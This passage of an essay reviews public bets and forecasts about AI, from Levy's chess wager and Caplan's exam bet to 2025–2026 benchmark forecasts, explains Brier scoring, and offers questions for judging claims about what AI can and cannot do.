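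Chollet had given a general rule in 2024. He wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Like Tesler's, the rule always refers to whatever machines still get wrong, but it can be met, since people may run out of such tasks. Inventing something new is hard for most people. If the fourth test asks for inventions that ordinary volunteers cannot produce, Chollet will have abandoned the rule, and he should say whether that is because AI has met it. Until the foundation publishes the tasks, nobody outside it can tell whether he has kept to the rule.

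### A chess player's ten years

David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, made the best-known bet against a machine. In August 1968 he beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a casual game in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy bet him £500 that none would win a match against him under tournament conditions by the end of August 1978. Levy was earning less than £900 a year. Other researchers, including Seymour Papert and Donald Michie, joined in and raised the total to £1,250.

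In 1976 Levy wrote that he would win his bet and would still win if its period were extended by ten years. He added that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". Two years later, in Toronto, he beat the best program of the day, Chess 4.7, by 3½ points to 1½. He lost one game, though, and said afterwards that the program was much stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet. He wrote, "Now nothing would surprise me (very much)."

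Levy then put up $1,000 for the first program to beat him, and the magazine *Omni* added $4,000. Deep Thought won the money in December 1989, beating him four games to none. Levy's claim about ten extra years had held, with about a year to spare. His remark about the world champion was wrong, but he had not bet on it. He had already changed his mind after a match he won, whereas most people revise a claim only when they lose.

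### An economist marks an exam

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had won all of his public bets that had come due. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT a midterm exam from his labour economics course, and it got a D. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, bet him $500 that by the end of January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of six of Caplan's exams.

In March OpenAI released GPT-4. Caplan gave it the same exam on which ChatGPT had earned 31 points out of 100, and it earned 73, an A in his class. Some readers suspected that GPT-4 had learned from his blog post, which included the questions and model answers. He gave it a new exam, and it got an A again.

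Caplan had not yet lost the bet, because GPT-4 had succeeded on only two exams and he would lose only after five. He could have waited almost six years before saying anything, but he wrote that AI enthusiasts had "cried wolf for decades" and that GPT-4 was the wolf. He had graded the exams himself, as he grades his students', so the result could not be blamed on a grader who favored the machine.

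Caplan conceded quickly partly because he had picked a task he understood well. Most people who doubt that AI can write a novel or run a company could not judge the result in an afternoon.

### Five pictures and a premature victory

In the spring of 2022 people noticed that image generators mixed up the details of a request. Asked for a red cube on a blue cube, a program might swap the colours. Gary Marcus called this "the wall", meaning the programs could not combine the parts of a description into a whole. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, thought ordinary progress would fix it. A commenter called Vitor replied that solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", as hard as building general intelligence, and offered to bet.

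An index of passages from the blog, *Gary Marcus*, preserves the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five requests and take ten pictures for each:

- A library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder.
- An oil painting set in a factory, where a man looks at a cat that is wearing a top hat.
- A digital picture of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail.
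- A 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick.
- Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct "in every particular". DALL-E 2, the leading program at the time, met this standard for none of them, although Alexander was tempted to count its picture of a farmer in front of a cathedral.

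Three months later Alexander announced that he had won the bet. A Google employee had run the requests on Imagen, a newer program. Google did not let it draw people, so Alexander had replaced the human figures with robots. He judged that Imagen had drawn three of the five requests correctly. Vitor did not concede, and other readers disputed details in the pictures.

Marcus objected that five requests were too few to show that a program could combine descriptions reliably. Alexander granted that this was a useful caution, but said he had claimed only "some evidence". Both were right about different things. The bet asked whether a program could manage three particular scenes in ten tries each, while Marcus was asking whether one could be trusted with any scene. Passing at three scenes in ten tries each is compatible with failing most of the time. If a program draws a scene correctly one time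 in five, the chance of at least one good picture in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Alexander had to wait for the agreed date. By 2025 ChatGPT's image generator could draw the scenes, people included, and *Gary Marcus* lists Alexander's post from that year as "Now I Really Won That AI Bet". Image generators had done what Vitor thought would take general intelligence, and few people called them generally intelligent. Alexander, the enthusiast, had caused the quarrel about terms by claiming victory early on substitute evidence. If Vitor, the skeptic, had changed the humans to robots and declared victory after the program failed, enthusiasts would have called it moving the goalposts.

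### Marcus's offers

Marcus has offered several bets, and the first did not test a real disagreement. In 2022 he offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of failures in its reasoning about objects, time and causes. According to Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined because he also expected them to find such failures.

They disagreed about whether more of the same training would eventually remove such failures, so Alexander published probabilities. He gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 somebody would have a language model that made few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. He put the chance of reaching AGI with at most minimal changes of approach at 40 per cent, and Marcus put it at 10. Both men put numbers on record, though a single outcome will not settle who was better calibrated.

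Marcus also responded to Elon Musk, who thought AGI might arrive before 2029. He listed five things that no AI would do by then:

- Watch a film and explain what is going on.
- Read a novel and answer searching questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
- Turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a program can check.

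If AI did three of them, he would admit that he was wrong. He offered $100,000 and other people raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk never replied. Machines now translate proofs into Lean on a large scale, so at least one item looks settled. No robot is close to being able to cook in an arbitrary kitchen. Since nobody accepted the bet, nobody is responsible for judging the other three.

Miles Brundage, who had recently left a senior policy job at OpenAI, did accept a bet at the end of 2024. He and Marcus agreed on ten tasks, four of them close to items on the Musk list. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, as a panel decides, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds Brundage breaks even only if his chance of winning is

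20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 0.91.

Three of the ten tasks are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays and make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery, with little or no human help. AI can fail only two tasks, so it must do at least one of these three, and if it does just one, it must also do all seven of the others. Alexander complained that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily. He wrote that Marcus's public statements suggested AI was mostly hype, but the bet would let Marcus claim victory even if AI made a Nobel-quality discovery and fell short of a Pulitzer. That is a little unfair, since the discovery would be enough if AI also did the other seven tasks. But Alexander was right that Marcus could win the bet and still have been wrong about hype.

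The bet has another year to run, and the panel may have trouble deciding whether the Riemann proof counts. Mathematicians would rank it with any Nobel-winning work, but there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, and both sides agreed to the phrase "little or no human involvement" without defining "little".

### Brooks marks his own predictions

Rodney Brooks, who has spent much of his career building and selling robots, told *Wired* in 2002 that people dismiss each success of AI as mere computation. On 1 January 2018 he published dozens of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. For instance, he predicted that a robot able to find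 its way around almost any American home would not exist before 2026, even as a laboratory demonstration, and that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028.

A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain date fails only if the event comes sooner, so a skeptic who chooses late dates will score well in any field where progress disappoints. Brooks still took risks. He predicted that a conversational program with a long memory and no obvious repetitive habits would not exist, even in a laboratory, before 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. He can answer that it soon forgot what users had told it, but his prediction held only by a few weeks or on a favorable interpretation.

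He had also predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he counted this prediction as correct, naming large language models, and admitted that a year earlier he had expected something else. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge would have said that the advance came from scaling up deep learning, which is close to the opposite of what the prediction implied.

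On 1 January 2026 Brooks reviewed his list of predictions for the eighth time and added new ones for the next ten years. One is that deployable robot hands will still be far clumsier than human hands after 2036. Readers can check that themselves, just as they can count cities with driverless taxis. Only he judges the vaguer items, but he leaves the old wording and his yearly comments in place, so anyone can see how he reached each verdict.

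### Who judged, and who agreed to play

Fixed terms produced a quick and undisputed result when somebody could mark the task by rules that predated the bet. Levy relied on tournament chess and Caplan on the grading scale for his students. Terms involving pictures, discoveries and "little or no human involvement" were also fixed in writing, but the parties had left the hard part of judging for later. The ARC organizers had an exact score and still got into an argument over what software a model could use while taking the test.

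None of these skeptics rejected a result that met the terms they had written, but several conceded less than an opponent might want. Kocijan and colleagues gave up the Winograd test but kept their doubts about machines' common sense, and Chollet gave up his timeline but kept his view of plain language models. The loser of a bet has to pay, but may keep the belief that led to it. Caplan conceded the most, and did so before he owed anything.

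Putting the terms in writing also protects skeptics. Alexander wrote in 2023 that Marcus was "doomed", meaning that if fifty great advances were predicted and only one arrived, people would remember the one and laugh at him, even though he had been right about the rest. If a skeptic lists ten tasks and a deadline, and only one is done by then, people also have to count the nine that machines did not do.

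These cases are weak evidence about skeptics in general. Caplan bets as a matter of principle, Levy bet on his own skill, and Brooks set out to hold forecasters, including himself, to account. People who volunteer for such tests probably dislike being wrong more than they dislike admitting it. Tetlock's experts had not volunteered for a public wager, and most of them explained their failures away. The skeptics most likely to change their criteria are also the most likely to turn down a bet, so they leave no terms for anyone to check.

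## Whose forecasts were worse, the skeptics' or the enthusiasts'?

Levy, Caplan and Brooks volunteered to have their claims checked. Most people who talk about the future of AI never do, so a comparison of skeptics and enthusiasts has to include remarks that weren't meant as bets. The two groups also tend to make different kinds of claims. Enthusiasts usually say that something will happen by a certain year, and if it hasn't happened when that year ends, they were clearly wrong. Skeptics often say that something will never happen, which a single event can refute but waiting can't confirm.

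From the 1950s to the 1990s, the enthusiasts' best-known forecasts gave dates that were far too early. In the last few years, the usual mistake has been to underestimate the machines, and some of the keenest enthusiasts have made it too.

### Simon's ten years

In November 1957 Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech written with Allen Newell. A computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

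None of Simon's predictions had come true by the end of 1967. Three of them more or less came true about thirty years late. Hofstadter heard the mazurka by David Cope's program in 1995, EQP solved the Robbins problem in 1996 and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. It is debatable whether the Robbins problem was important enough, or whether Hofstadter counts as a critic. Still, Simon was much closer to the truth about what computers would do than about when. Dreyfus expected digital computers to make little progress in chess or difficult mathematics, which looked right in 1967 but had proved wrong by 1997.

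Simon's later forecast was worse. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes him as saying in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but sixty-one years later they are not. The site also lists Hans Moravec, who was right that machines would prove theorems before they could do housework, but was confident in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. The site leaves out forecasts that succeeded, so it cannot show how often enthusiasts are wrong.

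### The monkey in the tree

Dreyfus thought the enthusiasts kept making the same mistake. A program did well on a small, tidy problem, its makers announced that they would soon solve the full problem, and then progress stalled. In 1954, for example, a program with a 250-word vocabulary translated a few dozen Russian sentences, and its makers talked of solving translation within a few years. Dreyfus replied that a first success does not show that the rest will follow, because the rest may be hard for a different reason. He later called the mistake the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

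The argument is a good warning, but it doesn't show which first steps lead nowhere. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, and sixteen years later people flew across the Atlantic. To tell which first steps will lead further, somebody has to find out whether the method keeps working as the problem grows.

In *AI prediction case study 2*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the predictions in Dreyfus's 1965 paper "astoundingly prescient". They wrote that computer scientists had reasonable grounds to ignore him as an outsider, but that he foresaw that the optimism of 1965 would fade and understood why ambiguity in language would be so hard for computers. They faulted him for taking his predictions to extremes, as when he wrote that AI might be near its limits. They also credited him with seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off, which seems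 generous, since Mac Hack was playing in tournaments two years later.

Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the forecast was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

One reader of the case study called Dreyfus a professional naysayer and argued that if his answer to everything is "never", he is right only by chance and nobody can learn to forecast from him. Another replied that Dreyfus had been right in 1965, and generally for the right reasons.

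### Radiologists and general intelligence

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still need radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

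This combines an admission with two of the familiar excuses, that the claim was about something else and that only the date was wrong. Hinton's mistake also resembled the one people made about chess. He treated one difficult skill, reading scans, as a proxy for a whole profession, but radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's forecast as missed, along with three by company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fifth settled forecast, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. One out of five is poor, but a forecaster who was right half the time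 would get one or none right out of five about 19 per cent of the time. The site also picks the loudest predictions, which are probably not the most careful.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are harder to score because the term has so many meanings. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In December 2024 *The Information* reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. A very capable system that lost money would meet the charter's definition but not the agreement's. By August 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super useful term".

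Enthusiasts can move the goalposts too, by loosening a definition to announce success or tightening it to excuse a delay. Accusing them of this requires the same standard of proof as accusing skeptics. If a company uses one definition in its mission statement and another in a contract, its forecasts are harder to check, but that isn't enough to prove that it moved the goalposts.

### How to score a probability

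Anyone can score a forecast that includes a probability. The usual method is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the forecast, and square the result. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Somebody who gave a 10 per cent chance to something that then happened scores

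(0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

The 10 per cent forecast would have scored 0.01 if the event had not happened. A person who says 50 per cent about everything always scores 0.25, and a person who says "impossible" about something that happens scores 1.

One bad score proves little, since things with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Scores are informative when somebody averages them over many forecasts and compares them with those of a simple rule. Suppose that a skeptic gives ten milestones a 10 per cent chance each, and one of them arrives. The average score is

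(0.81 + 9 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.09.

Someone who said "impossible" all ten times would score 0.10. That is nearly as good, and much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent, but it requires no knowledge of AI. A reader of the Dreyfus case study made the same point with an exercise from a machine-learning class. If three-quarters of the examples belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" is right 75 per cent of the time, and any clever program has to beat that.

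### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what those leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen would have done pretty well.

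Todd had himself underestimated the pace of progress, most clearly on the FrontierMath benchmark. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on it by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but AI reached 94 per cent in September 2026. He blamed two mistakes. He had not known whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also thought in percentage points, although early progress on a benchmark often comes in doublings. A score that starts at 2 per cent reaches 10 per cent after four years if it gains two points a year, but 32 per cent if it doubles every year.

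The result depends on whom one asks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey about where several benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, and the one bad miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The table sets some of these forecasts beside the results:

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
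|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annual rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
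| FrontierMath score (survey median) | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (survey median) | 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench score (survey median) | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In December 2024 the median estimate of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve one of the unsolved problems for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars in about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one already, although nobody had formally validated the result. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had put the chance of such a success by December 2027 at 7 per cent, which gave him a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this progress, and Gary Marcus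 called his forecast "pure fantasy".

However, most forecasters had also expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. An earlier analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that participants in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. People seem to be worse at predicting how well machines will do on tests than how slowly the world will change as a result. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones, and judged that overall they had got the pace "just right".

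### Enthusiasts who were too slow

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures AI abilities by how long a human expert would need for the same task. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon for software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 12 hours.

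With ten months of the year left, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revised the year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. The horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate 12 hours in February would become only about 35 by December. The 12-hour measurement was very rough, with a plausible range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Cotra acknowledged this and doubted that anybody would be able to build tasks to measure the horizon at the end of the year, in which case nobody will be able to score the new forecast as they could the old one.

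The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 per cent. The scenario's predictions had been too fast, as its critics expected.

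By November the same group's forecasts had proved too slow. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the boldest of their models had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 per cent chance. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, so Lifland and colleagues scored their model against another estimate, not a known result.

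They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Others revised their forecasts too. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported experts saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of these changes but complained that many people were only making updates they should have made earlier. The companies had been describing their own acceleration for months, he argued, so METR's report should not have shocked anyone. He also thought some forecasters were now overreacting, and put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent.

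### Grading Marcus, Zitron and Kurzweil

Marcus has written so much about AI that his critics and admirers can each easily find passages that support their view. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, describes a more systematic assessment that appeared in March 2026. Language models extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022 and scored each one against the evidence available on 2 March 2026. Claude did the main scoring, and ChatGPT separately checked 164 themes against documents that AI companies had published.

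Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and did best when he pointed to specific technical faults, such as security holes. Claude judged that the evidence supported 57 per cent of his 120 claims about hallucination (language models making up facts) and contradicted 41 per cent of his 63 claims about a financial bubble. The evidence was strongest against his claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, which he made more often as that evidence accumulated.

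These percentages are less reliable than they look. In a discussion on the site frontpage, the dataset's creator agreed that no human had verified the verdicts, and that Claude had stored them without reasons or sources. If Marcus is right that language models are unreliable, Claude's verdicts on his claims are unreliable too. Other readers found that many "supported" claims were opinions or truisms, such as that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. One objected that Marcus uses obvious truths about today's models to support much grander claims about where AI is heading. Someone who makes nine such remarks and one wrong prediction of collapse is right 90 per cent of the time, but the wrong prediction matters most to a reader who acted on it.

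Marcus also graded his own seven predictions for 2024 and counted all of them as correct. A critic he had asked to assess them gave him 3.25 out of 7. They agreed that companies had cut prices and that nobody had found a robust cure for hallucination. Marcus had predicted 7 to 10 models as good as GPT-4, but the critic counted more than 20. Marcus had also predicted "modest lasting corporate adoption", but the critic thought hardly any technology had spread faster, though other readers pointed out that trying a product is not lasting adoption.

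Marcus and the critic disagreed most about Marcus's prediction of "no massive advance", which he had explained as no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. GPT-5 did not appear in 2024, but the critic marked him wrong because OpenAI had shown o3 in December. Marcus replied that he had specified how to judge the prediction and deserved credit for it. He has a point, since in January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 within the year at 76 per cent, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.58. But "no massive advance" is a broader claim than the criterion he gave, and o3 was a massive advance.

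Ed Zitron, who writes that AI companies are doomed, has a worse record. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu took a list of Zitron's predictions that ChatGPT had compiled, read the original posts, dropped any predictions that couldn't be proven wrong, and checked the rest. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025. He also wrote that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million.

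Zitron predicted that within two years OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Some opponents say Zitron predicted only the collapse. Luu left the prediction out of the scoring because nearly any company that loses money must do one or the other.

Luu had earlier checked enthusiasts' forecasts in the same way. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil often say that 86 per cent of his predictions came true, but Luu checked the same predictions and found that 7 per cent had. Kurzweil's admirers and Zitron's both defend their man by saying he was early rather than wrong.

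### "Such claims always fall"

When skeptics make a new claim that machines cannot do something, enthusiasts often argue by induction that this claim will fail too, since people have made such claims for seventy years and machines have gone on to do those things.

People are more likely to remember skeptics' claims that machines have proved wrong, so the skeptics' record looks worse than it is. Suppose that skeptics have made 100 claims and 40 of them have turned out wrong. If people still talk about 80 per cent of those 40 and 10 per cent of the other 60, they remember 32 wrong claims and 6 that have held up. It will seem to them that 84 per cent of the claims were wrong, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

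Many skeptical claims have held up, although people seldom retell them. ALPAC's doubts about useful machine translation were right for many years after 1966. David Levy was right in 1976 that no chess program would beat him in a match for another ten years, and Dreyfus was right that writing down common sense by hand would fail. Progress will not overturn Turing's theorem that no machine can solve certain problems. Marcus said that no robust solution to hallucination would arrive in 2024, and language models still make up facts at the end of 2026.

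When an enthusiast's forecast missed its date, anyone who had doubted it had made a correct claim about machines. This includes people who doubted Simon's 1965 forecast or Musk's forecast for 2025.

Most of these claims included a date or named a method. Undated claims that no machine will ever do some task have done much worse, partly because they can be refuted but never confirmed. That is a reason for skeptics to attach dates, but it does not show that any particular claim will be refuted soon.

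Skeptics also generalize from the past, concluding that AI always stalls. Dreyfus relied on this induction, and between 1960 and 1990 it predicted better than the enthusiasts' induction did. Since 2022, the enthusiasts' induction has predicted better for computer tasks with checkable answers, but there is much less evidence that it works for household robots or the economy.

Some claims are now too close to call. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew the claim, saying that the models could now reason through such questions and solve open problems in mathematics. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, then reported that a team of ten professional forecasters still beat the ten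 best AI systems, by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier and was now far too small to be statistically significant.

### What a bad record is worth

After a claim fails, listeners should trust the person's next claim less, by the amount calculated earlier. But a bad record is still useful if the forecaster is always wrong in the same direction and by about the same amount, because listeners can correct for it. Todd did this by allowing company leaders up to three times as long as they asked for, and Lifland and Kokotajlo lengthened the timeline of their own scenario in the same way. The correction fails when the error changes direction, as theirs did between February and November.

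If a skeptic would say "impossible" whether or not a milestone was near, the forecast is uninformative even when it is right. Hearing it should neither raise nor lower a listener's estimate of how likely the milestone is.

A forecaster's record in one subject is also a poor guide to their record in another. The Marcus dataset, though flawed, suggests that he is more reliable when he says a product has a security hole than when he says an industry is about to collapse. Hinton was wrong about what would happen to radiologists, but he was right that neural networks would work, which he maintained for decades when few people agreed with him.

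A bad forecasting record also doesn't refute an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but doubts that superintelligence must quickly follow. Even if AI becomes better than people at AI research, progress in other fields may depend on data that people still have to collect, and METR measured only AI research. This argument extends Dreyfus's point about first steps to a much longer step. Enthusiasts can answer it by showing that skill at AI research carries over to other work, but not by pointing out that skeptics were wrong about chess.

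## How to read a present claim that AI cannot do something

A skeptic's past mistakes do not show whether the latest claim is true, so a reader has to examine the claim itself. Five questions help:

1. What exactly did the person say, and when? Many people remembered Dreyfus as saying that computers could not play chess, which he never wrote, and overlooked the forecast he did get wrong.
2. Is the claim about today's systems, a date, one method or every possible machine? "AI cannot yet do this" can be true in October and false in December without anybody having made a mistake.
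3. Which model did the testers use, and is it still among the best?
4. What result would refute the claim, and did the claimant name it beforehand? The ARC organizers set a score of 85 per cent and paid the prize when a program passed it.
5. What did the claimant say when an earlier claim fell? Hofstadter named the belief he was giving up, which is a reason to take his remaining doubts seriously.

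People most often forget to ask which model was tested. In July 2026 Epoch AI released a test of whether models learn from experience, based on the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ran the headline "A board game AI can't master". Within five months, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models had improved substantially over ten games. The headline was fair for the models available in July, but anyone who repeats it now without its date is wrong. Epoch published both results, so it also does well on the question about earlier claims.

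### The same questions for claims of success

When a company announces that its machine has done something, a reader can ask what exactly the machine did and whether that is one result or a general ability. The reader can also ask which model did it, with what settings and after how many attempts. A careful company will also report its failures and correct an announcement that turns out to be false.

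In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the company's new model as "the world's most intelligent". No single test measures that, but the firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an index. In its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points below one from Anthropic. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but the model reached that score only when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

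Even an independent score should be reported with its date. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) listed the same model at 53 points instead of 61 by the end of September, presumably because the firm had changed the index. A company that compared its new model's score with a rival's score from a month earlier could misstate the gap by eight points, even if both scores were genuine.

In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argued for independent evaluation of such claims in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* "An operating system" could mean anything from a student exercise to a rival to Windows, and the price may not include failed attempts.

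### Does AI improve mainly where a computer can check the answer?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". A computer can check whether the machine succeeded at a verifiable task, such as a proof in Lean, but somebody has to judge the result of an open-ended one, such as a research project.

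There is good evidence that a gap exists. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a test in which the group gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the unpublished papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both. The group called this early evidence.

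Epoch AI found a similar contrast between models' progress at a game and their performance at its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models tried 11 tasks from that work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and could not yet replace Epoch's staff. In six months, the best models had gone from struggling with the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, and reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

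The evidence that the gap is *growing* is weaker, because showing growth requires measuring open-ended work the same way at least twice. Rejections can also hide progress. Suppose reviewers score papers out of ten and accept those with at least six. If successive agents write papers worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, reviewers reject all four, and the agents seem not to be improving. When the next agent's paper scores 6, the gap seems to close suddenly.

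The claim also seems too broad if it covers all work that needs a human judge, since machines have done well at translation and short passages of prose. It holds up better for long projects. Machines have done well at long formal proofs but badly at research papers, although a largely machine-written novel won a Japanese fantasy contest.

To refute the claim, someone would have to measure performance on both kinds of task on the same scale, such as how often a machine beats an expert. If machines win 90 per cent of the time on checkable tasks and 10 per cent on open-ended ones, the gap is 80 points. If the figures two years later are 95 and 60, the gap has shrunk to 35. The checkable tasks must still leave room for improvement, because a machine that already wins every time cannot score higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)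 reports that such tasks are getting harder to find for the abilities that matter for AI research.

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with better models. If the gap narrows, they could fairly concede that they had expected it to grow and now think automated AI research is closer. Saying instead that research had been a checkable task all along would be moving the goalposts. They could still consistently hold their separate view that organizations change more slowly than machines improve.

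Narayanan and Kapoor have a good record on that separate view. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies that transformed the world. Their group's 2026 description of AI as "transformative" is therefore consistent with the essay, though it may look like a retreat from "normal".

### Can AI invent a research method?

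In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarized a test in which AI models tried to match a recent human invention called SDPO. SDPO trains a language model on its own earlier mistakes, after the model has learned to predict text. The researchers chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialized chip to find a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

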